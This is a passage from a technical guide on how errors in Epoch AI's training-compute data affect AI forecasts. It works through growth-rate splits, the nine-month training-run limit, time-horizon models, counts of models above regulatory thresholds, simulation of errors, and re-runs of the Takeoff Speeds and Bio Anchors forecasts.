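With no slowdown, the wait is 2.9 years. Only the second row combines a training time and a compute trend for the same kind of models, so it best fits a forecast about frontier language models.

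Shares of growth are even easier to misuse than growth rates. Epoch AI says that training time has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Removing a third of fivefold annual growth, on a logarithmic scale, would leave 2.9-fold a year. But 1.4-fold annual growth in training time accounts for only 21% of fivefold growth on that scale, and removing it leaves 3.6-fold a year.

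Developers could also make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster. According to the draft page, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding chips faster helps only until the largest runs use as much of the world's chip supply as developers can devote to them.

### The nine-month limit

Epoch AI expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The argument comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run. Starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms. The best length is the point at which a short delay gains exactly as much as it loses:

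longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of algorithmic progress)

The rates in this formula are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Epoch AI's 2025 update uses growth factors of 1.35 for chips and 3 for algorithms, which give rates of 0.30 and 1.10. One divided by the sum of these rates is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

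Algorithmic progress has the greatest influence on this result. With twofold progress a year the limit would be 12 months, and with sixfold progress it would be less than six months. Replacing the 1.35 for chips with the dashboard's current figure, 1.49, shortens the limit only from 8.6 months to 8.0. The 2022 version of the calculation gave 1.2 years because it used a slower rate of algorithmic progress, taken from research on image models. Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress from its notable-models dataset, so the limit on compute growth depends partly on the same data as the estimate of that growth.

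The 2025 update also leaves out rising budgets, which give developers another reason to wait. Epoch AI argued that rising budgets have little effect because developers can add newly bought chips during a run, which is correct if algorithms stay the same. But in May 2026, Epoch AI added a case to the 2022 report in which developers can add chips but have to keep the algorithm they started with. Much of the compute then arrives late in the run, when the algorithm is out of date, so starting later is more attractive. With the 2025 inputs and spending growing 2.4-fold a year, the formula for this case limits runs to 6.9 months. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, they would reach that limit about eight months sooner, around September 2026.

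If training time grows more slowly, it reaches its limit later in the forecast, and compute growth slows less when it does. Starting from a 100-day run at the beginning of 2025, training time that grows 1.4-fold a year reaches the 8.6-month limit in late 2027. At 1.13-fold a year, it reaches the limit in late 2032, and compute growth then slows much less.

There is also reason to doubt that developers plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested the theory on past models. Only 95 of 746 training runs had enough information to test, mostly because the rest had no recorded length. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years old and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run ends, which makes a late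 purchase less wasteful than the theory assumes.

The longest run in that sample took six months, which is consistent with a nine-month limit. In a comment on the post, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected runs to last no more than about a year. A forecaster should therefore treat a slowdown as plausible once runs last around nine months, and assume that training time levels off gradually rather than stops growing on a particular date.

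### Spending and performance per dollar

The other common split divides growth into how much developers spend and how much compute a dollar buys. It suits questions about whether investors will keep paying. Epoch AI's dashboard currently lists growth of 3.5-fold a year in training cost and 1.49-fold a year in chip performance per dollar, both higher than older estimates still in use.

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9, and Epoch AI still gives 2.4 on a separate page about costs. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), published in May, used the dashboard's figure of 1.37-fold a year for growth in performance per dollar. Multiplying these two older figures gives compute growth of 3.3-fold a year, compared with 5.2-fold for the current pair. A forecaster should take both figures from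 the same date and check that they cover similar models and years.

The growth in training cost from GPT-4 to Grok 4 falls between the old and new rates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and that Grok 4, released 28 months later, cost $500 million. Each year, cost grew about threefold, compute grew 3.9-fold, and compute per dollar grew 1.3-fold.

Cottier and colleagues calculated the spending figures by multiplying the chip-hours in each run by the value a chip loses per hour, rather than taking them from company accounts. The chip-hours are often the same ones used to estimate the run's compute. The loss in value depends on how quickly newer chips improve, so growth in performance per dollar also affects the spending figure. They assumed that performance per dollar grows 1.38-fold a year. Assuming 1.49-fold instead would add about 21% to the estimated cost of a run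 on new chips.

The cost data may also not reflect revisions to compute estimates. Epoch AI has lowered its compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but its table lists a training cost of $600,000. JFT, a Google image model from the same year, used slightly more compute but cost $20,000. AlphaGo Zero's listed cost probably still includes the cost of its simulated games. Such high costs near the start of the series make spending appear to grow more slowly.

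The split also depends on whether "spending" means the cost of one training run or the purchase price of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. Longer training raises the cost of a run but not the purchase price of the cluster.

Cottier and colleagues found that purchase prices grew 2.5-fold a year. For its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI derived threefold yearly growth in spending from its compute trend, assuming that training runs lengthen 1.13-fold a year. If it had assumed 1.4-fold, it would also have got 2.5-fold growth. Part of Epoch AI's apparently faster spending growth therefore comes from its lower estimate of how quickly runs are getting longer.

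The figure for performance per dollar changed partly because Epoch AI now measures something different. Its earlier analysis compared leading chips at their release prices, including a share of the server cost. The new estimate covers 24 kinds of chip, weights them by how much buyers spent on each, and leaves out server costs. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay for them, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

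The new growth rate for performance per dollar, 49% a year, has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and covers only 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters of the period gives about 40% a year. A forecaster who extends the 49% rate assumes that another generation of chips will soon bring a similar jump.

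The new measure also adjusts for number format, while Epoch AI's compute figures do not. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100, a dollar can buy twice as many FLOP, but the measured performance per dollar stays the same. Multiplying this measure by spending therefore underestimates growth in recorded compute whenever developers move to shorter number formats.

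## Work out how far an error moves the forecast

A reader can work out the effect of most errors in compute data by hand. An estimate that is three times too high moves a typical forecast by about eight months, or not at all, depending on how the forecaster defined the target. An error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. When an error affects many records at once, a short simulation works better than a formula.

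### Errors in the starting level

Suppose a forecaster's figure for current compute is too high by a factor *k*. The true distance to the target is then *k* times greater than the forecaster thinks, and compute needs extra time to cover it:

delay in years = log(*k*) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If the figure is too low by the same factor, the target arrives that much earlier. The target itself does not appear in the formula, so the shift is the same for a target ten times away as for one a million times away. The growth rate does matter. The table applies the formula to the margins behind Epoch AI's three confidence labels:

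| Error in current compute | 2.5-fold growth | 4-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Confident) | 14 months | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10 times (Likely) | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 31 times (Speculative) | 45 months | 30 months | 26 months | 23 months |

The first column is roughly the compute growth that would remain if training runs stopped getting longer. An error in the starting level therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects a slowdown than to one who expects the trend to continue.

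Estimates of the same model's training compute often differ by less than the labels allow. The two ways of calculating Grok 4's compute differ by less than a factor of two, which moves a forecast by at most five months if compute grows fivefold a year. For GPT-4.5, the hardware estimate is three to five times the benchmark estimate, so a forecast that starts from that model could move by 8 to 12 months.

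The shift disappears if the forecaster defines the target as a multiple of the same estimate. "A hundred times Grok 4" is 2.9 years away at fivefold annual growth whatever Grok 4 used, because any error changes the start and the target by the same factor. If the forecaster instead sets the target at 5 × 10^28 FLOP and Grok 4 used half the recorded amount, the date moves five months later. Legal thresholds are fixed numbers of FLOP, so an error in the starting estimate always has its full effect on forecasts about them.

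An error in one compute estimate can affect a target twice. One example is a forecast of when a model will first exceed GPT-4's training compute by the same factor that GPT-4 exceeded GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimates that factor at 68, so the target is 68 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the target in about eight months. But if GPT-4 used only half its recorded compute, both the factor and the compute it multiplies are halved. The target then falls by a factor of four to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 had already passed.

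### Errors in the growth rate

The time needed to reach a compute target is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so an error in the growth rate has a larger effect on more distant targets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A target that requires 10,000 times as much compute would take 6.6 years to reach at fourfold growth, 5.7 years at fivefold and 5.1 years at sixfold. Counting from Grok 4's release, the arrival date ranges from August 2030 to early 2032. For a target that requires only 100 times as much compute, the same interval moves the date by nine months.

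Forecasters can use this to decide which error to investigate first. If the target is about 900 times current compute, assuming 4-fold instead of 5-fold growth moves the forecast date as much as a threefold error in the starting level. The growth rate matters more as the target gets further away, so the starting level is the larger concern only for closer targets.

### Random errors and errors that grow

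Forecasters usually estimate a growth rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. If each compute estimate is off by its own random amount, unrelated to release date, the errors make the line's slope less certain but don't bias it up or down.

The uncertainty that random errors add to the growth rate depends on the number of models. Suppose 30 models are released at even intervals over five years, and compute grows fivefold a year. If every record is correctly labeled Confident, random errors alone give the measured annual growth a 90% range of 4.4-fold to 5.7-fold. The range is 3.8 to 6.6 if every record is Likely, and 3.3 to 7.6 if every record is Speculative. These ranges leave out real differences between models, which widen the uncertainty further. With ten times as many models, each range would be about a third as wide on a logarithmic scale.

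Errors that grow over time change the slope of the trend line. If estimates are accurate at the start of a five-year period but three times too high by the end, they overstate annual growth by a factor of about 1.25, since 1.25 to the fifth power is about 3. True growth of 4-fold a year then looks like 5-fold. The forecast also starts from a level that is three times too high. A forecaster who trusts both numbers expects compute to reach 10,000 times that estimated level in 5.7 years, but at the true growth rate it would take 7.4.

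Estimates of compute growth could plausibly be wrong in either direction. Imputing compute from benchmark scores with a fixed curve overstates the compute of newer models. Assuming constant utilisation understates it if utilisation is rising. If utilisation rises 1.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, hardware estimates that assume no change would show true growth of 5-fold a year as 4.5-fold.

An error that appears suddenly can still tilt a trend. Suppose estimates leave out post-training compute, which is half the total for models from the last year of a five-year series and negligible for earlier ones. The measured growth rate falls from 5-fold to about 4.4-fold a year, almost as much as if the same twofold error had built up over all five years.

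Because a constant error leaves the slope unchanged, forecasters should look above all for changes in how Epoch AI or the developers counted compute.

### When compute is used to explain performance

Random errors have a different effect when a forecaster plots performance against compute. Compute is then on the horizontal axis, and errors spread the points sideways. A model with an overestimate sits too far to the right for its score, and a model with an underestimate sits too far to the left. The fitted line becomes flatter:

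measured slope = true slope × true variance in compute ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Both variances refer to the logarithm of compute. If the true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, errors of the size the Confident label allows would reduce the slope by 8%, Likely errors by 27% and Speculative errors by 45%. The reduction is larger when the models' compute varies less. If the standard deviation among frontier models is only half an order of magnitude, Likely errors would reduce the slope by 60%, making compute appear to matter much less than it does.

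*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how much can depend on this slope. It places models on a single capability scale and defines the slope, *k*, as the number of capability points gained when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. Its central estimate of *k* is 0.168, which implies that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The yearly reduction becomes fourfold with the slope from Meta's Llama 2 models (0.20) and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1 (0.12).

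A flatter slope raises the estimate of algorithmic progress because it attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year. If compute grew fivefold a year and the true slope were 0.22, algorithmic progress would be 2.4-fold a year. Errors of a likely size in the compute estimates could flatten the slope to 0.16, and the same calculation would then give 6.2-fold a year.

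The paper avoids most of this error by measuring the slope within families of open models, whose developers published enough information to calculate compute well. This limits the sample to three families of four models each. Using every model with a compute estimate gives a steeper slope, 0.22. That slope is biased in the other direction because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so it includes some of the algorithms' contribution.

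An error in the slope can spread to other forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI research could speed itself up, takes the effect of compute on capability from Epoch AI's work and assumes that algorithmic progress has the same effect. It treats this effect as the best measured of its four main quantities. If noise has flattened the slope, the model will understate what both compute and algorithms contribute. Separately, the paper notes that the two effects are equal only if algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it recommends measurements at several scales to test this.

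### Compute and algorithms share the credit

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement in performance that growth in compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for example, fits a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and data, and lets the effective amounts of both grow over time as methods improve. If compute estimates grow faster than actual compute did, researchers will credit compute with too much of the improvement and underestimate algorithmic progress.

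An error in estimated compute growth can be canceled by the opposite error in estimated algorithmic progress when the two are multiplied to get effective compute. Suppose performance data imply that effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. A forecaster who thinks training compute grew 5-fold a year will attribute the remaining 3-fold growth to algorithms. If training compute actually grew 4-fold, algorithms contributed 3.75-fold, and the product is still 15. A forecast that extends both trends therefore gives the same date in either case.

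The errors cancel only if both rates come from the same data and cover the same period. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about 4-fold a year and conservatively estimates growth in effective compute at about 10-fold, which leaves a 2.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms. It also cites an estimate of about 6-fold for algorithmic progress in recent models. Multiplying that by 4 would give 24-fold, but the two rates may not cover the same models or years. If they don't, any error in the 4-fold figure would change the total by the same proportion.

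Overestimating compute growth can also inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress, so the two errors add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates how much compute various innovations save at different scales, then uses Epoch AI's estimate of 4.1-fold yearly compute growth to convert scale into years. If compute really grew more slowly, the same savings took longer to arrive, and algorithmic progress was slower too.

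The errors also affect the forecast if growth in compute slows. A forecaster who attributed too much of past AI progress to compute will overestimate how much the slowdown will reduce future progress.

### A worked example with time horizons

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is a good test case because it predicts capability directly from compute growth. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, and AIs usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

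Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours. They ran each AI about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI's time horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the AI has a 50% chance of success. Across frontier models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

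Whitfill and colleagues link this growth to compute in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gains.
2. Algorithmic gains come from experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, everything that drives the horizon is proportional to compute growth.

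The forecasting formula follows from this, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future compute growth ÷ past compute growth

The estimates of past compute are based on OpenAI's research and development spending from 2018 to 2025, converted from dollars into FLOP. The early spending figures come from tax filings that OpenAI made as a nonprofit, and the later ones come from Epoch AI. The conversion reverses the method that Cottier and colleagues used to estimate training costs. The estimates are therefore not fully independent of Epoch AI, though they do not use its estimates for individual models. The estimates of future compute are based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press.

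In one projection, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The historical growth rate of compute affects the forecast only if future growth differs from it, because otherwise the two cancel. The table shows how long the time horizon takes to grow 64-fold, for example from 2.6 hours to a working month of 167 hours. The slowdown columns assume that compute growth drops immediately to 2-fold a year. The algorithmic rates come from the 207-day doubling time and from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%.

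| Past compute growth | Implied algorithmic progress | No slowdown | Compute slows, algorithms do not | Both slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 4.4-fold | 3.4 years | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 4-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.4 years | 4.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 5-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.4 years | 5.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.4 years | 5.7 years | 8.8 years |

The last column uses the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The first row is close to their own data, since they found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The other rows cover Epoch AI's interval for frontier training compute. Replacing the OpenAI series with Epoch AI's fivefold rate, while keeping the same future growth, would add almost two years to the forecast. Part of that difference would not be an error in either source, because the OpenAI rate covers all of the company's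 research and development and Epoch AI's covers single training runs.

The table also shows that the wait depends more on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute than on the exact growth rate. At fivefold past growth, whether algorithmic progress slows changes the wait by 2.7 years, while moving from fourfold to sixfold growth changes it by at most 2.0 years.

The evidence for the model's main assumption is decent but limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope fits both families well. The trend flattens somewhat at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

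The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research, which rules out AI speeding up research on its own. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. In November 2026, for instance, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If so, a compute slowdown should delay capabilities by less than the last column shows.

Newer horizon data would change the forecast more than any plausible revision of the compute data. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Using 131 days instead of 207 cuts every figure in the last column by 37%. A forecaster who makes this change should also measure past compute growth from 2023, to be consistent.

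The same distinction between constant and growing errors applies to time horizons. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy raises the estimates for all models together. Errors that affect only long tasks are a bigger problem for the trend, because only the newest models can do those tasks. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) explains that random errors in human task times barely affect the trend, but systematic errors on long tasks could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its updated set. Since May 2026, it has warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

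### Counts above a legal threshold

When a forecast counts the models above a compute threshold, an error in a model's estimate affects the count only if it moves the model across the threshold. A 10% error can do this to a model near the threshold, while a model far above it would still be counted after a 300% error. The count's sensitivity to errors therefore depends on how many models have estimates close to the threshold.

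Many of the estimates are close to the threshold. Of the 25 numerical estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, and three more are below 2 × 10^25. If all of Epoch AI's outside estimates were twice the true values, eight of these nine models would drop off the list. The ninth, Inflection-2, would stay because its developer reported the figure. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were under the threshold but could not rule out. Adding all of them would expand the list from 33 models to 55.

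Errors can change the count at 10^26 FLOP by an even larger proportion. Apart from GPT-4.5, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above that threshold, and Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 extended below it. GPT-4.5's benchmark estimate was below the threshold and its hardware estimate was above it. The count could therefore be one, two or three. Kumar and Manning's forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* started from a count of two.

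These errors are less serious for a forecast of when the count will reach some number. If every estimate is too high by the same factor and the whole distribution of models grows fivefold a year, a twofold error means that any given count is reached only about five months later than forecast. A forecaster should say whether the forecast is about the count or the date, since an error that changes the count by a large proportion may move the date only slightly.

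Random errors also inflate the count of models above a threshold. More models are just below the threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly included than wrongly left out. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025 and 33 above 10^25 soon after, so the number falls about threefold for each order of magnitude. At that rate, random errors the size of the Likely margin would make the count about 25% too high. Errors the size of the Confident margin would add only 5%.

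A better method is to add up each model's probability of being above the line. A model with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a Confident label has about a 56% chance of being above it, if nothing else is known, so it should add 0.56 to the expected count instead of 1. Models estimated to be below the line add their smaller probabilities. For models without an estimate, the forecaster has to judge the probability from the developer's resources.

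Regulators should eventually have better estimates than outsiders. The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate their compute from hardware or from the model's design, but the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If compute grows fivefold a year, a 30% error moves the forecast by two months. Even with this margin, it would be unclear whether the six models closest to the threshold are above or below it.

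### How to simulate the errors together

A forecast usually contains several of these errors at once, and selecting the largest models makes their combined effect hard to calculate. A simulation can estimate that effect by repeating the forecast with many possible versions of the data. Sevilla and colleagues ran a simple simulation of this kind in 2022. They drew 1,000 random samples of their models and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, a range that matched the differences they had found between two estimation methods. They did not include errors shared by several models.

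A fuller version needs six steps:

1. **Save one copy of the data and the rule for selecting models.** Write the forecast as a calculation that runs from the raw records to the final date or count, including any target that depends on a model's compute.
2. **Draw an error for each record.** For a bell-shaped error in the base-10 logarithm, the confidence labels on Epoch AI's *Estimation* page correspond to standard deviations of 0.29 for Confident, 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative. If the notes give a narrower range for an important model, use that instead.
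3. **Add errors that several records share.** Draw one factor for each group of estimates that rely on the same assumption, such as closed models with an assumed utilisation. Draw another error that grows with release date. If one record depends on another, as Inflection-2.5 depends on GPT-4, pass the error on.
4. **Select the models again, refit the trend and recalculate the forecast.** The top ten will differ between draws. Repeat from step 2 several thousand times.
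5. **Drop influential models one at a time.** Do the same for whole developers, since xAI alone supplied two of the three largest recorded runs of 2025.
6. **Report the spread.** Give the median and the range that contains 90% of the results, then the largest shift from dropping a single model or developer.

Selecting the models again matters because the largest estimate is often an overestimate. If ten models all used the same amount of compute and their estimates had errors of the size a "Confident" rating implies, the highest estimate would on average be almost three times the true value. This affects a forecast that starts from the largest known run more than one that starts from the fitted trend.

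Refitting the trend without individual models shows whether the result depends heavily on one record. In a series of ten models released evenly over five years, a threefold overestimate of the last model's compute raises measured growth from 5-fold to 5.6-fold a year. With 30 models, the same error raises it only to 5.2-fold. The two AlphaGo records had an even larger effect on the recent growth measured for frontier models in Epoch AI's 2024 data.

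The size of the shared errors in step 3 has to come from judgement, because each label describes a single record. A reasonable starting assumption is that the bias in the newest records builds up over five years, reaching a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. Anyone who finds that too pessimistic can also run the simulation with a factor of 1.5 and show both results.

Bootstrapping over models cannot replace this step. Every sample is drawn from the existing records, so it contains the same errors and omits any model missing from the database. If all the recent estimates are double the true values, they stay that way in every sample, and the fitted lines have similar slopes that are all wrong.

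More data makes this problem easier to overlook. Suppose a trend uses 300 models over five years, all with Likely-sized errors, and measured growth is 5-fold a year. If the errors are all independent, the 90% range for growth is 4.6-fold to 5.5-fold a year. Including the shared error that grows over time widens the range to 3.9-fold to 6.3-fold. For a target four orders of magnitude away, the forecast dates span about eight months with the first range and almost 21 months with the second.

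The final spread is most useful when compared with the spread from assumptions unrelated to compute data. In the AI Futures Model, for example, METR notes that changing the parameter that controls how quickly growth in time horizons speeds up can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. A forecaster with that much uncertainty elsewhere gains little from better compute estimates that narrow the forecast by a few months.

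## Re-run the forecast on older and newer data

A simulation uses assumed errors, but Epoch AI's data have also changed in ways that anyone can check. Running the same forecast on last year's file and on this year's shows how far those changes moved the result. The forecaster also needs to know why the data changed, because new evidence about AI, unlike a new way of counting the same models, is a good reason to move the forecast date.

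### Four reasons why an input changes

A figure from Epoch AI can differ between two versions for any of these reasons:

- Epoch AI corrects a record, for example by replacing a benchmark-based estimate with one from hardware.
- Epoch AI adds a record for an older model that it had missed or had not considered notable.
- Epoch AI changes a definition, as it did in 2024 with its rule for frontier models.
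- The world changes. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Only corrections, additions and new definitions revise the past. A forecast that moves because chip sales slowed is working as it should.

A revised estimate can look like a real change to an outside reader. A summary of Epoch AI's findings lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. The November 2026 dashboard lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The two pages alone don't show whether SpaceXAI installed more chips in the meantime or Epoch AI learned about chips that were already there.

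Epoch AI's database practices can also make one kind of revision look like another. The *Epoch Database Guide*, a manual from early 2024, explains that the list of notable models hides any record that staff have marked "Wrong" or "Unverified". A hidden record that returns after a correction will look like an addition. A script also updated citation counts on the first of each month, so an old model could become notable without anyone editing its entry by hand. If staff knew only a model's year of release, they entered 1 July, and finding the real date later could move the model by up to six months.

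### The 2025 update of the Takeoff Speeds model

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, published in 2023, is the clearest example of a forecast re-run with newer figures. It simulates how spending, better chips and better algorithms increase effective compute until AI can do every task in the economy, with AI speeding up the research along the way. John Crox updated the model in 2025, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes in his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

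Crox changed two things. Epoch AI's newer figures raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. A new estimate of how much work AI could already automate lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox ran the model with each change alone and then with both:

| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
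| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change depends little on any database. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% of tasks automated to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox judged that systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Under the model's assumption, those two numbers determine the requirement for full automation. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. A re-run today should replace this estimate first, because it describes models that are two years old.

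Crox credited Epoch AI's figures with about half of the eleven-year shift, but the dates in the table suggest somewhat less. The new growth rates bring the forecast forward by about five years if applied first and about three if applied second, because faster growth saves less time when the target is closer. Anyone who reports how much a single input moved a forecast should therefore try both orders.

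Crox did not publish separate runs for physical compute and algorithms, but a simple calculation can separate them. Davidson assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves about 1.9-fold growth in physical compute. Crox's figures were roughly 4-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithms. If effective compute starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows at a constant rate, the waits are:

| Rates updated | Growth in effective compute | Wait for 10^36 FLOP | Wait for 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
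|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5-fold | 22.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Physical compute | 5.2-fold | 12.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Algorithms | 5.8-fold | 11.8 years | 7.0 years |
| Both | 12-fold | 8.3 years | 4.9 years |

These waits don't match the model's dates because growth in the model is not constant. AI speeds up research in the later years, and under the original settings, physical compute growth slows to about 25% a year after 2029, when training reaches its maximum share of the world's computing. But the table shows that compute and algorithms contributed about equally. Physical compute therefore accounts for roughly two of the eleven years.

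Even those two years came from Crox replacing an assumption of slow growth with an existing measurement, not from a revision of Epoch AI's records. Sevilla and colleagues had published growth of 4.4-fold a year in 2022, the year before Davidson's report. The shift is therefore not evidence that the data are unstable.

For the algorithmic part, Crox worked backwards from Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research effort brings 1.25 doublings of software performance, so Crox raised the growth in research effort from 18% a year to 140% to match that estimate (2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3). If Epoch AI revises its estimate, the 140% will have to change too.

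### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Davidson built on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, and took a weighted average of the estimates. She then projected when effective compute would reach that level, with a median date in the early 2050s.

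According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch AI later estimated at 200%. They also made a smaller mistake by ignoring that training runs would get longer.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest, AlexNet, to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers had been able to optimise directly for this narrow test but could not do so for human-level AI.

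On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold progress. The rest was already present in the original measurement, which was based on matching AlexNet, an easy task by 2019. Alexander points to later research showing that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The estimate therefore rose from 30% to 200% largely because researchers measured something different. Adding more image models to the old study would not have revealed this problem.

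Algorithmic progress was the largest single source of error on either account of the original forecasts, but its share of the total error depends on which account is right. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On those figures, algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the shortfall. Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and 12-fold for the new rate, which makes the share just over half. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, so the number may be a mistake in one of the two places.

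Alexander also writes that Epoch AI's numbers moved the forecast from Davidson's model to 2030. In Crox's results, those numbers alone give late 2034, and getting 2030 also requires the new estimate of current automation.

That makes the compute requirement look more important than Alexander suggests. He argues that Cotra's choice of biological comparison hardly mattered, because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out and a few orders of magnitude are small when twelve remain. But Crox lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude. Compute would take 9.3 years to grow that much at the rate in Davidson's model, but 3.4 years at 12-fold annual growth. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects slow growth.

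New compute data can't correct every part of the requirement. Cotra assumed that current AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly from comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, reports David Schneider-Joseph's criticism that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. An input like that will stay the same in every re-run, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

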